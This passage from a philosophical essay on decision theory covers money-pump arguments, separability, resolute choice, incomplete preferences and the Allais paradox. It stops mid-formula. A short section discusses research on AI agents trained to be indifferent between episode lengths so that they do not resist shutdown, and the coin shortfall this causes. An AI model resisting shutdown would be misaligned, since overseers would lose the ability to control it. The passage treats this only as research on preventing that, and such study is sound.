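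She may still prefer C to A at node 3 but keep A because that was her plan. She would then be choosing against her preference and violating separability, since her choice between the same two outcomes would depend on what came before. Or she may prefer keeping A as planned to getting C by abandoning her plan. In that case she does what she prefers and respects separability, but the outcomes at node 3 are no longer just A and C, because their descriptions now include the plan. Gustafsson rejects both possibilities, for different reasons.

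### Hammond's argument from consequences

Nobody can change the past, so it seems sensible to consider only what one's choices will bring about. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned a version of this thought into an argument for expected utility theory. Johanna Thoma's paper *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) divides the argument into two requirements. Sophistication requires an agent to use backward induction and to choose, at each node, what she then prefers among the prospects open to her. Consequentialism requires her to end up where she would have if she had chosen a complete plan at the start. (Other writers use "consequentialism" to mean separability.) Hammond defends the second requirement by arguing that if the same consequences are within reach but she chooses differently in stages than all at once, something other than consequences must be influencing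 her. Given some technical assumptions, anyone who meets both requirements maximises expected utility.

Thoma tests the argument with the example of Frieda, who can choose between two bets on a draw with a hundred tickets. One wins $1 million if any of eleven tickets comes up, and the other wins $5 million if any of ten of those eleven comes up. Before the draw she prefers the bet on $5 million, since her chances are poor either way. But if she has to choose after hearing that one of the eleven tickets has come up, she prefers $1 million for certain to a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. According to sophistication she should then take the million, while consequentialism requires her to take the gamble, as she would have done at the start.

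According to Thoma, no single account of Frieda's ends supports both requirements. If her end at each moment is to get the best prospect then open to her, she should take the million, and it doesn't matter that she would once have chosen differently. If her end is to have faced the prospect that was best as judged from the start, she should gamble, and sophistication is a mistake. If both matter to her, she needs to compromise, but that doesn't give her a reason to adopt preferences that never conflict in this way.

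Hill (2020) objects to the comparison between staged and one-off choices, because only someone who chooses in stages knows that she will learn something before she has to decide. Hill thinks that decision theorists have misstated the requirement that later choices agree with earlier plans, and that the supposed conflict disappears when they state it properly.

The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina agree that Frieda should carry out her original plan, but they give up separability. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina writes that a risk someone ran that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than in the sense of being irrelevant. Before the announcement, Frieda ran an 89% risk of getting nothing. In Machina's view, that risk can still matter to what she does next, much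 as the first course matters to what someone orders for dessert.

### Machina's parent

A parent has one treat, which can't be divided, and two children, whom we can call Ann and Ben. The parent is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but prefers tossing a coin to either. Write V(p) for the value to the parent of giving Ann a chance p of the treat and Ben the remaining chance. Then

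V(½) > V(1) = V(0)

If the parent maximised expected utility and cared only about who got the treat, V(½) would be the average of V(1) and V(0), and therefore equal to both.

Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann wins. A parent who ignores the past now compares giving Ann the treat, worth V(1), with tossing again, worth V(½), and tosses again. As long as the parent assumes each time that the next toss will be the last, this repeats after every toss, and neither child ever gets the treat.

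Most parents would just give Ann the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the parent would have given Ben the treat after tails, but tosses again after heads, Ben's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Ann's is ¼. This explanation doesn't cover a parent who would toss again after either result, since the children's chances would then stay equal. But a toss that the parent won't honour gives neither child a real chance. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, that Ann has a right to the treat once she has won.

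Bradley and Stefánsson then consider a harder case, which we can adapt by adding a third child, Cal, who would enjoy the treat slightly more than Ann or Ben. The parent can give it to Cal, or toss a coin between Ann and Ben. Before the toss, the parent prefers tossing, because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, giving the treat to Cal does slightly more good, so a parent who considers only the future will ignore the result. A parent who foresees this will not toss the coin. They find this too pessimistic, since people often use coins to treat each other fairly and then accept the result. They suggest that having a chance is a benefit in itself, and that the parent would destroy this benefit by ignoring the coin. Because the parent can foresee having this reason to honour the result, the parent can toss the coin and keep to it.

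If we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat, the parent violates separability by following the coin. If we also include whether the parent honoured a fair toss, separability holds and the parent prefers the fair outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson think the parent's behaviour is rational whichever description we use. Gustafsson could agree that it is rational and choose the second description, because under his rule two outcomes are different when someone can rationally care about the difference. So the parent's behaviour does not refute separability, though it shows that people can have good reasons to care about what has already happened.

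Bradley and Stefánsson don't think Frieda has such a reason. After the announcement, she can avoid all remaining risk by taking the million, and sticking to her original plan would preserve no benefit from the risk she ran earlier. They therefore disagree with Machina about how much of the past matters. The parent should honour the toss because ignoring it would undo something valuable, but it is hard to see what valuable thing Frieda would undo by taking the million.

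### Keeping to a plan against one's preference

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan even where one would choose otherwise without it. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's description of it as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. Jaffray asks why the later selves should cooperate, since game theory predicts backward induction for players who don't. He answers that a person's successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

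The candidate could plan at node 1 to refuse every offer, and then keep A at node 3 although she prefers C. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already take into account everything she cares about, so it is irrational for her to keep A if she prefers C. A defender might reply that the plan benefits her, because without it she would have ended up with A− or B. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but at node 3 her alternative to A is C, which she prefers.

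He also points out that she preferred C to A when she made the plan. This makes her unlike Ulysses, who wants his later self to stay tied to the mast. The candidate's earlier self would have been pleased to learn that she would refuse twice and then swap. So at node 3 her earlier and later selves have no conflict for cooperation to resolve.

Two other versions of resolute choice do not require her to act against her preference. In one, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she wants A most. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the dean, that counts against those preferences. In the other, adopting the plan makes her unable to abandon it. He finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can usually still break it.

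Gustafsson also objects to both versions that changing one's preferences or binding oneself is an extra option, which the original decision tree does not include. If we add it, we can also add a cost high enough that she would not choose it. This objection is convincing if escaping the dean would take hypnosis or a signed contract, but less so if she only has to make up her mind, since it is hard to see how anyone could charge her for that.

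Under a weaker rule, people should keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. This rule doesn't protect the candidate, because she prefers C to A. The rule matters more for people who have no preference between keeping to their plan and abandoning it.

### Judging a whole series of choices

Jaffray describes a more modest commitment that still prevents money pumps. He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy gives at least as much whatever happens, and more in some case. Each of the agent's successive selves promises only to make choices that belong to at least one undominated strategy. No undominated strategy includes paying a fee that the agent could refuse without losing any opportunities, so this commitment rules out paying at node 1 of the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate can then follow her preferences, which lead her to B at node 2. Like the self-regulating agent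 whom Ahmed defends, she loses the full professorship but pays the dean nothing.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, reaches a similar result while discussing Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well*. One of Andreou's main examples is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man attached to a device that causes pain. Each time he turns it up one setting, he gets money, and he always prefers the next setting to the one he is on. But he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, which makes him rich and leaves him in agony. Andreou thinks his preferences may be rational, but he should not follow them all the way up. He can judge some settings good and others terrible, and rationality requires him to avoid a series of choices that leaves him in a worse category than he could have reached.

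Thoma argues that we can derive this advice from preferences alone if we apply them to the series as a whole. She uses Gustafsson's own lenient rule for choosing among several options, which permits A, B or C but not A−. If the rule applies to the final outcome of the agent's whole series of choices, the agent must refuse to pay at node 1, even though she prefers A− to the B she will get by refusing. This is her only choice against a preference, and the same rule already lets her take A from a list that includes C, although she prefers C to A. Thoma concludes that the main obstacle to avoiding the money pump this way is time-slice rationality, the view that requirements of rationality apply only to a person at one time.

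Gustafsson can reply that the agent has no reason to turn down A− when she prefers it to what she will otherwise get. But this reply assumes that we should judge her choices one at a time, and Thoma questions that assumption.

Thoma also doubts that people's preferences always define their ends. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, she supposes that Frieda can pay a small fee before the draw to bind herself to the gamble on $5 million. Frieda prefers to pay, because she foresees that she would otherwise take the safe million. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up with less money than if she had kept the fee and gambled anyway. Thoma agrees that this is a real failure if outcomes are all that matter to Frieda. But in that case, her preferences between gambles matter only as means to good outcomes. Thoma compares her to a Cookie Monster who cares only about the number of cookies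 it eats. If it could give up 40 cookies for a fifty-fifty chance of 100, its love of cookies would not settle whether to take the risk. Frieda's desire for money doesn't settle whether to gamble either, so she can go against her preference for the safe million and save the fee.

The candidate cannot use quite the same defence, because her preferences are between jobs, not gambles. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, extends the defence by treating a person's more basic desires as her ends. For the candidate, these might be desires for a better title and more pay. Her preferences between jobs sum up these desires, and she might sometimes set aside or temporarily change one of those preferences without neglecting any of the desires. Thoma concludes that the ban on cyclic preferences applies only to people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

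This defence works only if saying that the candidate prefers C to A leaves open how well each job serves her deeper desires. Gustafsson takes her preference to be a final judgement that already includes everything she cares about, which would leave her no deeper desire to appeal to at node 3. If Thoma is right, she can escape the money pump, but only by treating at least one of the preferences in her cycle as something she need not always act on.

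### Evaluating policies

Some decision theorists reject separability because they think we should evaluate policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every possible situation. A puzzle called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma shows why. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, announces the result and asks a player for $100. The player receives $10,000 if the predictor foresaw that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

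If the coin lands heads, the $10,000 depends on what the player would have done after tails, so paying now only loses her $100. The same reasoning applies if it lands tails. A player who follows separability therefore refuses in both cases and gets nothing, while a player whose policy is to pay ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay about Gustafsson's book, argues that problems of this kind refute separability and, with it, Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. A defender of separability can answer that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally, and that a rational player would bind herself in advance if she could. But whatever happens, the player who refuses does worse than she could have done, and money-pump arguments use the same kind of loss to try to show that something is wrong. A defender who dismisses her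 loss therefore needs to explain why the candidate's loss is more serious. One difference is that what the candidate gets from the dean depends only on her own choices in the tree, not on what she would have done in another situation.

If the candidate evaluates policies, she compares the four ways of answering the dean and rejects the one that leads to A−. She still doesn't know which of the others to follow, because each leads to a job she ranks below another. She can pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, but then she faces Gustafsson's question about why she should refuse something she prefers.

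The same essay suggests that an agent who pays to go from one city to another and back again may care about the route as well as the destination. Such an agent does not need to reject separability, because the journey is part of what it wants.

### The sunk-cost argument

If the candidate wants to keep to her plan, or wants not to have been pumped, the descriptions of her outcomes should include whether she kept to it or was pumped, and she can refuse the dean without acting against any preference. Gustafsson considers another explanation, that she refuses because a second-order preference for being steadfast overrides her ordinary preferences. He replies that such a preference should be part of her overall preferences. It must then be rational to have, like any other concern with the past.

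His argument that it is not starts from the last node of the standard pump, in which the candidate swaps A for C, then C for B, and is then offered A− for B. She ordinarily prefers A− to B. But now she would be paying for a job that she could have kept for free, and she dislikes that so much that she prefers to stay with B. In full, the argument against her runs as follows:

1. She can no longer have A without the fee, whatever she does at this node.
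2. A loss that she suffers whatever she does gives her no reason to prefer one option to the other.
3. Paying for what she could have kept is bad only because she could have kept it for free.
4. So at this node she has no reason to mind paying for it, and minding it for its own sake is irrational.
5. "A− when she could have kept A" is therefore the same outcome as A−, which she prefers to B, so she should accept.

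Gustafsson argues for the third and fourth steps mainly by asking why she would care, at this point, that she could once have had A. He adds that being pumped is still irrational, since it is irrational to pay for something one can keep for free. Paying for something one can no longer have for free need not be irrational.

The first two steps seem right, but they cover only the loss of A. The candidate has lost the free professorship whether or not she accepts the last offer. But she has not yet paid for it, and can still avoid paying by keeping B. If she minds having paid for something that was hers, that is not a sunk cost, because her next decision determines whether it happens. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which says that her only good reason for minding this would be the loss of A.

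People who commit the ordinary sunk-cost fallacy make a mistake by their own standards. Someone sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive, although all he wants is an enjoyable evening and the money is gone either way. We can criticise him without saying anything about what he ought to want. The candidate makes no such mistake if she sincerely minds having been pumped and chooses accordingly. To call her irrational, Gustafsson has to say that having been pumped is not worth minding. The argument is needed only for people who care about the past, and they can reject its third step.

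Still, Gustafsson's question has some force. Most people dislike being pumped because they want to keep their money and possessions. If refusing the last offer would recover neither, we can fairly ask what refusing would achieve. Someone could answer, without contradicting herself, that she simply hates having been pumped, but that gives us little reason to share her attitude.

### From the last node to the first

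The standard pump does not work on people with foresight, so the argument also has to cover the Upfront Money Pump. There, a person can refuse to pay at node 1, while she still has A and has lost nothing, so there seems to be no sunk cost.

Gustafsson answers that if being pumped is all the agent minds, she would still end up with B after refusing to pay, because nobody could pump her after that and she would go back to her usual preferences. So at node 1 she knows that she won't end up with A for free whatever she does, and she is choosing between A− and B. Gustafsson concludes that she should regard A as a cost that "will be sunk". It would be irrational to turn down A− on the grounds that she could have kept A, when she can predict that she wouldn't.

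The argument looks weaker at node 1 of the Upfront Money Pump than at the last node of the standard pump. At that last node, A is no longer available, but at node 1 the agent can still keep it by refusing three times, and only her own later choices will prevent that. Gustafsson needs this possibility to say that she pays for something she could have kept for free, yet he tells her to disregard it when she decides whether to pay. These positions are consistent, since people can often predict that they won't do something they could do. But it is not obvious why she should find it pointless to mind paying for protection against her own later choices. Someone who pays a friend to hide his cigarettes may reasonably resent the expense, even if he knows he would smoke them otherwise.

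The argument also assumes that her concern with the past disappears after she refuses to pay. That is true if being pumped is all she minds, but not if she cares about something else about the path. The table compares three candidates in the Upfront Money Pump, who all have the same preferences between pairs of jobs. For the second and third, the concern is strong enough to outweigh those preferences when the two conflict.

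| What she cares about besides the jobs and money | Choice she foresees at node 3 | Choice she foresees at node 2 | Choice at node 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | takes C | takes B | pays | A− |
| Not being pumped | takes C | takes B | refuses | B |
| Keeping to her plan to refuse every offer | keeps A | refuses B | refuses | A |

If the candidate values her plan, refusing to pay leads to A, so she would not be giving up A− for a job she can predict she won't keep. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument against her. He relies on the claim that adopting a plan does not in itself give her a reason to stick to it. He thinks that whatever reasons she had at node 1 no longer apply at node 3.

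### Fairness, promises and finished work

The claim about bare plans is plausible for a decision made a minute ago that nobody else relies on, but much less plausible for other connections with the past. Suppose a man promises to sell his bicycle to a neighbour for $100, and then a stranger offers him $110. He cannot undo the promise, but he can still keep or break it, and the neighbour has a claim on him that the stranger lacks. If he refuses the extra $10 for that reason, we would not accuse him of honouring a sunk cost. The parent who gives Ann the treat after she wins the toss is in a similar position.

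A long project can matter in the same way without involving anyone else. Suppose two hikers are 20 kilometres from the end of a trail, one having arrived by bus that morning and the other having walked 2,000 kilometres to get there. If a storm makes the last stretch unpleasant, the first may sensibly go home while the second carries on, because only the second would complete the whole trail by walking the last stretch. The second hiker can therefore explain how the earlier effort bears on the present choice, which the man at the dull play cannot do.

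Gustafsson could allow for all these cases by counting the relevant facts as part of the outcomes. A person may rationally want to avoid breaking a promise, ignoring a fair toss or giving up a nearly finished walk. He can argue against the candidate without saying that the past never matters. But if he accepts these concerns, he can't dismiss hers just because it is about the past. He has to explain why keeping a promise to a neighbour is worth caring about for its own sake but keeping a resolution to oneself is not.

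He has a good explanation if she regards the plan only as a way to get the job she wants, because at node 3 she would rather have C and the plan no longer serves that purpose. A candidate who values being someone who carries out her decisions is harder to criticise. She loses something by swapping, just as the hiker loses something by turning back. If her attitude is rational, keeping A as planned and merely having A are different outcomes for her. She leaves the dean's office with the full professorship and all her money, and she has never chosen against her preferences.

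## Incomplete preferences and options already refused

A candidate with cyclic preferences can keep to a plan of refusing the dean only by acting against a preference or by caring about the plan itself. People with incomplete preferences may be able to avoid the money pump more easily, because when they have no preference between two options, they can choose based on what they have already refused. This never requires them to take something they like less. Philosophers disagree about whether this defeats the money-pump argument for completeness.

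### Why completeness needs its own argument

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that defenders of completeness have often said that "people, in the end, make choices". But a choice does not show whether the chooser was indifferent or had a preferential gap, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who takes a Fabergé egg over her long-lost wedding album might have no preference between them, even if the egg came with an extra dollar.

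Leonard Savage avoided the problem by working with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete, because nobody prefers each of two things to the other, but gaps in a person's preferences can stop it from being transitive. Suppose a shopper has a gap between an apple (A) and an orange (B), and the gap remains when the apple costs a cent (A−). Then A is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A−. Transitivity would require that A is not preferred to A−, but the shopper prefers A to A−.

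The argument for transitivity also depends on completeness. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C, yet neither have a preference between A and C nor be indifferent between them. This violates transitivity but creates no cycle to exploit. Without completeness, Gustafsson can still argue against cycles, including those that mix strict preference with indifference, but not for transitivity as a whole.

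To give gaps some practical effect, he stipulates that a gap between two options remains after some small souring of at least one of them. He then assumes that if the gap remains after some souring of one option, rationality requires it to remain after some souring of the other, because the perplexity behind the gap should be symmetrical.

### A pump that only permits the loss

The simplest money pump for preferential gaps, which Thornley traces to Ruth Chang, has two steps. The shopper starts with the apple, A. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

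```
Node 1: swap A for B?
 ├─ no  → keeps A
 └─ yes → Node 2: swap B for A−?
           ├─ no  → keeps B
           └─ yes → gets A−
```

She may accept the first swap, since she doesn't prefer the apple to the orange. She may accept the second, since she doesn't prefer the orange to the apple that costs a cent. If she accepts both, she has paid a cent for an apple she could have kept for free.

But she doesn't have to accept both. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one, the Single-Souring Money Pump, is non-forcing because she is always permitted to go along with it, but at some step she could rationally do something else. An exploiter therefore can't rely on it, and may end up only having traded an orange for an apple. It is also weak evidence against her preferences, because she can follow them and lose nothing.

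### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson builds a forcing money pump, starting with an argument that the shopper should refuse the first swap. Suppose that her beliefs and preferences are rational and that she accepts both swaps.

1. The series of choices is irrational, because she knew the whole tree and paid for what she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational.
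3. The choice at node 2 is not irrational. By separability, only A− and B matter there, and she prefers neither.
4. So the choice at node 1 is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So accepting the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to keep the orange.

The resulting rule of precaution is that she should not turn down an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and a second option, unless she prefers the second option to the soured version. If she follows this rule, she keeps her apple in the two-step pump but loses money in a longer one.

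Let A−− be the apple at a cost of two cents, and B− the orange at a cost of one cent. She has a preferential gap between any version of the apple and any version of the orange.

```
Node 1: swap A for A−?
 ├─ yes → gets A−
 └─ no  → Node 2: swap A for A−−?
           ├─ yes → gets A−−
           └─ no  → Node 3: swap A for B?
                     ├─ yes → gets B
                     └─ no  → Node 4: swap A for B−?
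                               ├─ yes → gets B−
                               └─ no  → keeps A
```

At node 4 she might take either option. So if she refuses the free orange at node 3, she could end up with the orange that costs a cent, and precaution requires her to take the free one. At node 2 she is then effectively choosing between A−− and B, and she might take either because she has a gap between them. So if she refuses at node 1, she could end up paying two cents for the apple, and precaution requires her to pay one cent now. She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

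Gustafsson shows that this reasoning, like the Upfront Money Pump, does not require her to trust herself after an irrational choice. But it uses several premises that the pump against cycles does not: that gaps are symmetrical, that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, and that the rationality of a choice does not depend on what comes later. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the money pumps against incompleteness need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

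The shopper's payment is also harder to see as forced by her preferences. The candidate paid the dean because she would otherwise have taken a job she liked less than the one she paid for. The shopper pays one cent to avoid paying two, but she could avoid paying two just by refusing the second offer as well.

### Remembering what one refused

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump, a shopper who swaps her apple (A) for the orange has turned down A. She prefers A to A−, so she refuses A− and keeps the orange.

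The table shows how the policy works in the Precaution Money Pump, starting from the end.

| Node | Already refused | Swap on offer | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A−, A−−, B | B− | only keeping A, since B− is worse than B |
| 3 | A−, A−− | B | taking B or going on |
| 2 | A− | A−− | only going on, since A−− is worse than A− |
| 1 | nothing | A− | either |

The policy removes the dangers that made her cautious. Refusing at node 3 can no longer lead to B−, and refusing at node 1 can no longer lead to A−−. If she refuses to pay at node 1, she will end up with either A or B. She prefers A to A−, and she doesn't prefer A− to B, so paying could leave her worse off but not better off. Under Gustafsson's general principle of precaution, she should now refuse.

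The policy alone does not quite determine her choice at node 1, where she has not yet refused anything. If she were certain that she would take the orange at node 3, she would be choosing between A− and B, and might pay because she has a gap between them. To rule this out, she must also compare A− with the free apple she could still keep. She can do this by choosing among whole plans at the start and rejecting any plan whose outcome is worse than another plan's.

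Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against a preference, provided that the agent knows the decision tree, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy did so after the agent had turned down X and could choose only Y or Z. The agent prefers X to Y, so the policy rules out Y. It also prefers Y to Z, so taking Z would go against a preference. By transitivity, it then prefers X to Z. Both remaining options are therefore worse than X, and an agent with foresight would not have turned down X to reach them.

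This proof requires preferences to be transitive, not just free of cycles. If the agent preferred X to Y and Y to Z but had a gap between X and Z, it might give up X, and the policy would then make it take Z over Y. Gustafsson's money pump for transitivity cannot rule out such preferences, because it assumes completeness. Thornley's defence of gaps therefore needs another argument for transitivity.

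John Wentworth's earlier *Why Subagents?* suggests trading only for something one prefers to what one has. This rule also defeats the two-step pump, but Thornley points out that it misses easy gains. Suppose the second offer were the apple with an extra cent (A+) instead of the apple at a cost. Under Wentworth's rule, the shopper would refuse to swap her apple for the orange, so she would never reach A+, even though she prefers it to her apple.

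### Plain outcomes

The shopper's preferences concern only fruit and money. Her past affects what she does, but it does not appear in the description of any outcome. She differs from the candidate who minds being pumped, for whom "A− when she could have kept A" was worse than A−. The shopper can think that an apple for a cent is the same outcome however she came by it, and still refuse it because she has turned down a free one.

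We don't have to redescribe the shopper's outcomes so that A− counts as worse after she has refused A. The candidate with cyclic preferences preferred C to the full professorship she was trying to keep, so she needed either a redescription or an act against her preference. The shopper doesn't go against any preference when she takes into account what she has already refused. Gustafsson's restrictions on what people may care about therefore don't apply to her, and to object to her policy he has to criticise the way she chooses.

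Thornley makes a related point in reply to a commenter who thinks that decision theory should consider only outward behaviour. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It has wasted money if its preferences are about flavours, but it may have got just what it wanted if they are about sequences of trades. We can't tell whether the agent has lost anything, or predict whether it will change its behaviour, until we specify what its preferences are about. Once we specify that they are about flavours, or fruit, we can watch the agent and find that it has gaps in its preferences and follows the policy.

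### Whether the last choice can be irrational

Gustafsson considers a policy much like Thornley's, under which people keep to their plans unless they prefer to abandon them. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required following this policy, but he thinks it does not. Suppose the shopper planned to keep her apple and has reached node 4. When she made the plan, she did not prefer A to B−. Her only reason to reject a plan that ended with B− was presumably that she could have B for free, and at node 4 she no longer can. Taking B− would make her refusal of B look foolish, but Gustafsson thinks this is a fault in the earlier choice and does not affect what she should do now.

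For the same reason, he rejects the idea that she should assume her past choices were rational and choose so that they turn out to have been. At node 2 of the simpler pump, the free apple is a sunk cost.

Thornley can partly avoid this objection, because he is asking what capable artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires. An agent may follow the policy even if breaking it would not be irrational, and it has good reason to, because the policy protects it from loss without ever going against its preferences.

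More is needed to answer Gustafsson's claim about rationality. A shopper who always follows the policy, and knows that she does, swaps her apple for the orange at node 1, turns down A− and goes home with the orange. According to the argument for precaution, her first swap was irrational. Yet she did not prefer the apple to the orange, and she correctly predicted that she would not go on to pay for anything.

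Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't assume anything about what she expects to do. If she slipped and took A−, some choice in the series would be irrational, and separability implies that it couldn't be the slip. But this seems a good reason to doubt separability when the agent has no preference between her remaining options. People who honour sunk costs are usually criticised for giving up something they want now for the sake of something already lost, but the shopper gives up nothing she wants more by keeping the orange.

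She could also deny that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Thoma's proposal to judge the series as a whole suggests this reply. Gustafsson objects that a requirement that nobody violates at any particular moment could not guide anyone, since people can only choose at particular moments. But Thornley's policy does guide the shopper at node 2, where following it means keeping the orange. Gustafsson may be right that nothing about A− and B themselves makes this the only rational choice. Still, he permits that choice, and it is enough to avoid the loss.

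### A formal version

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given its preferences. It may then pick any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. This second condition only narrows the set of acceptable plans, so it never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

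Petersen doesn't require full transitivity, only that the agent has no cycle of "at least as preferred" that includes a strict preference. This covers the agent who preferred X to Y and Y to Z but had a gap between X and Z. At the start, the agent rejects Y because it prefers X, and rejects Z because it prefers Y, so it takes X and never reaches the later choice.

Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule with backward induction neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. This result depends partly on the rule's reference to the past, since a version of backward induction that considers each way of breaking a tie but keeps no record of earlier options does not guarantee it.

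Such an agent may seem to be acquiring complete preferences as it goes. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's essay, says that from the outside it looks as if the agent assigns equal value to whatever it first had to choose between. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water. Petersen also proves limits on how far agents' choices can come to resemble complete preferences when they don't know what options may turn up later. If no new options appear, the choices do not become more complete at all.

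A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this just "frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent's choices become fixed at the outset instead of gradually. That is a fair description of a single run through a tree, where a shopper who plans to take the orange behaves just like one who prefers it. But separate choices can reveal the difference. Suppose a shopper sometimes takes the apple and sometimes the orange, whether or not the apple comes with an extra cent, but always prefers the apple with the cent to the apple without it. Her varying choices can't mean that she values the options equally, because the orange would then have the same utility as both versions of the apple, and she prefers one version to the other.

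People with transitive but incomplete preferences may make separate choices that form a cycle when they have to choose something, an observation that *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits to Michael Mandler (2005), among others. The shopper could take B over A on Monday, A− over B on Tuesday and A over A− on Wednesday. If these offers were unconnected, her choices would form a cycle without her having paid for anything she could have kept.

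### What such agents may still lose

An agent can avoid sure losses by its own standards and still miss a great deal by someone else's. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses artificial agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they would not resist shutdown. The agents collect coins in a simple grid and can make the game longer by pressing a button. The training rewards them for making each length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they can in whatever time they have.

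Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred. An agent that only wants coins presses the button and gets a hundred. A perfectly trained agent presses it half the time, and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness still gives it full marks, because it compares the agent's coins with the most available in a game of the same length:

½ × (1/1) + ½ × (100/100) = 1

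Thorstad points out that the shortfall has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. This is a loss for whoever wants the coins, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. But the shortfall is not a money pump, because the agent never ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had. It has no preference between one coin in a short game and a hundred in a long one.

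It is less clear what counts as a loss when chance is involved. Francis and Gustafsson consider a choice between two gambles on a fair coin. In terms of the shopper's fruit, with a plus sign for an extra cent, they are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the sweetened gamble, even though she has no preference between what the two gambles give her whichever way the coin lands. The sweetened gamble gives her the same chances of an apple and an orange as the plain one, plus an extra cent for certain. If she doesn't care which fruit goes with heads, the plain gamble is as good to her as one with the fruits swapped, and the sweetened gamble is better than that one however the coin lands.

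Francis and Gustafsson introduce poison, which is worse than either fruit in every respect, to show that she shouldn't care which fruit goes with heads. If a coin toss gives an apple on one side and poison on the other, nobody should care which side gives which. The same is true of an orange and poison. They then extend this indifference to the toss between the apple and the orange, using transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, under which we compare two gambles by ignoring the cases where they have the same result. A defender of gaps could question either premise, and Francis and Gustafsson allow that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational.

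The defender should also be careful about what to put in place of their view. One natural idea is to prefer a gamble whenever it gives a better result in some case and never gives a worse one, ignoring the cases where there is a gap. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads straight back to cycles. Suppose three cases are equally likely:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
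| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in the first case, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the second, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 in the third. All the other comparisons are gaps. A shopper who followed this idea would have cyclic preferences over the gambles, and the Upfront Money Pump would work on her.

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proves that the independence axiom conflicts with a principle called Negative Dominance when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Negative Dominance is the principle that if someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. Lederman suggests keeping Negative Dominance and giving up independence.

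Francis and Gustafsson instead reject the principle, using an example of two jobs. The first offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The second offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the first job, even if she could not rank it against either of the second job's possible packages.

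## Gambles, regret and the independence axiom

Lederman would give up independence to allow for people with gaps in their preferences. The best-known case against the axiom, however, concerns people without gaps. The French economist Allais published it in 1953, using prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. In the dollar version, a person chooses first between gambles 1 and 2 and then, separately, between gambles 3 and 4. The outcome of each gamble depends on which of a hundred tickets is drawn.

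| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Gamble 1 is a sure $1 million. Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Gamble 3 is an 11% chance of $1 million, and gamble 4 is a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3.

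No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0)

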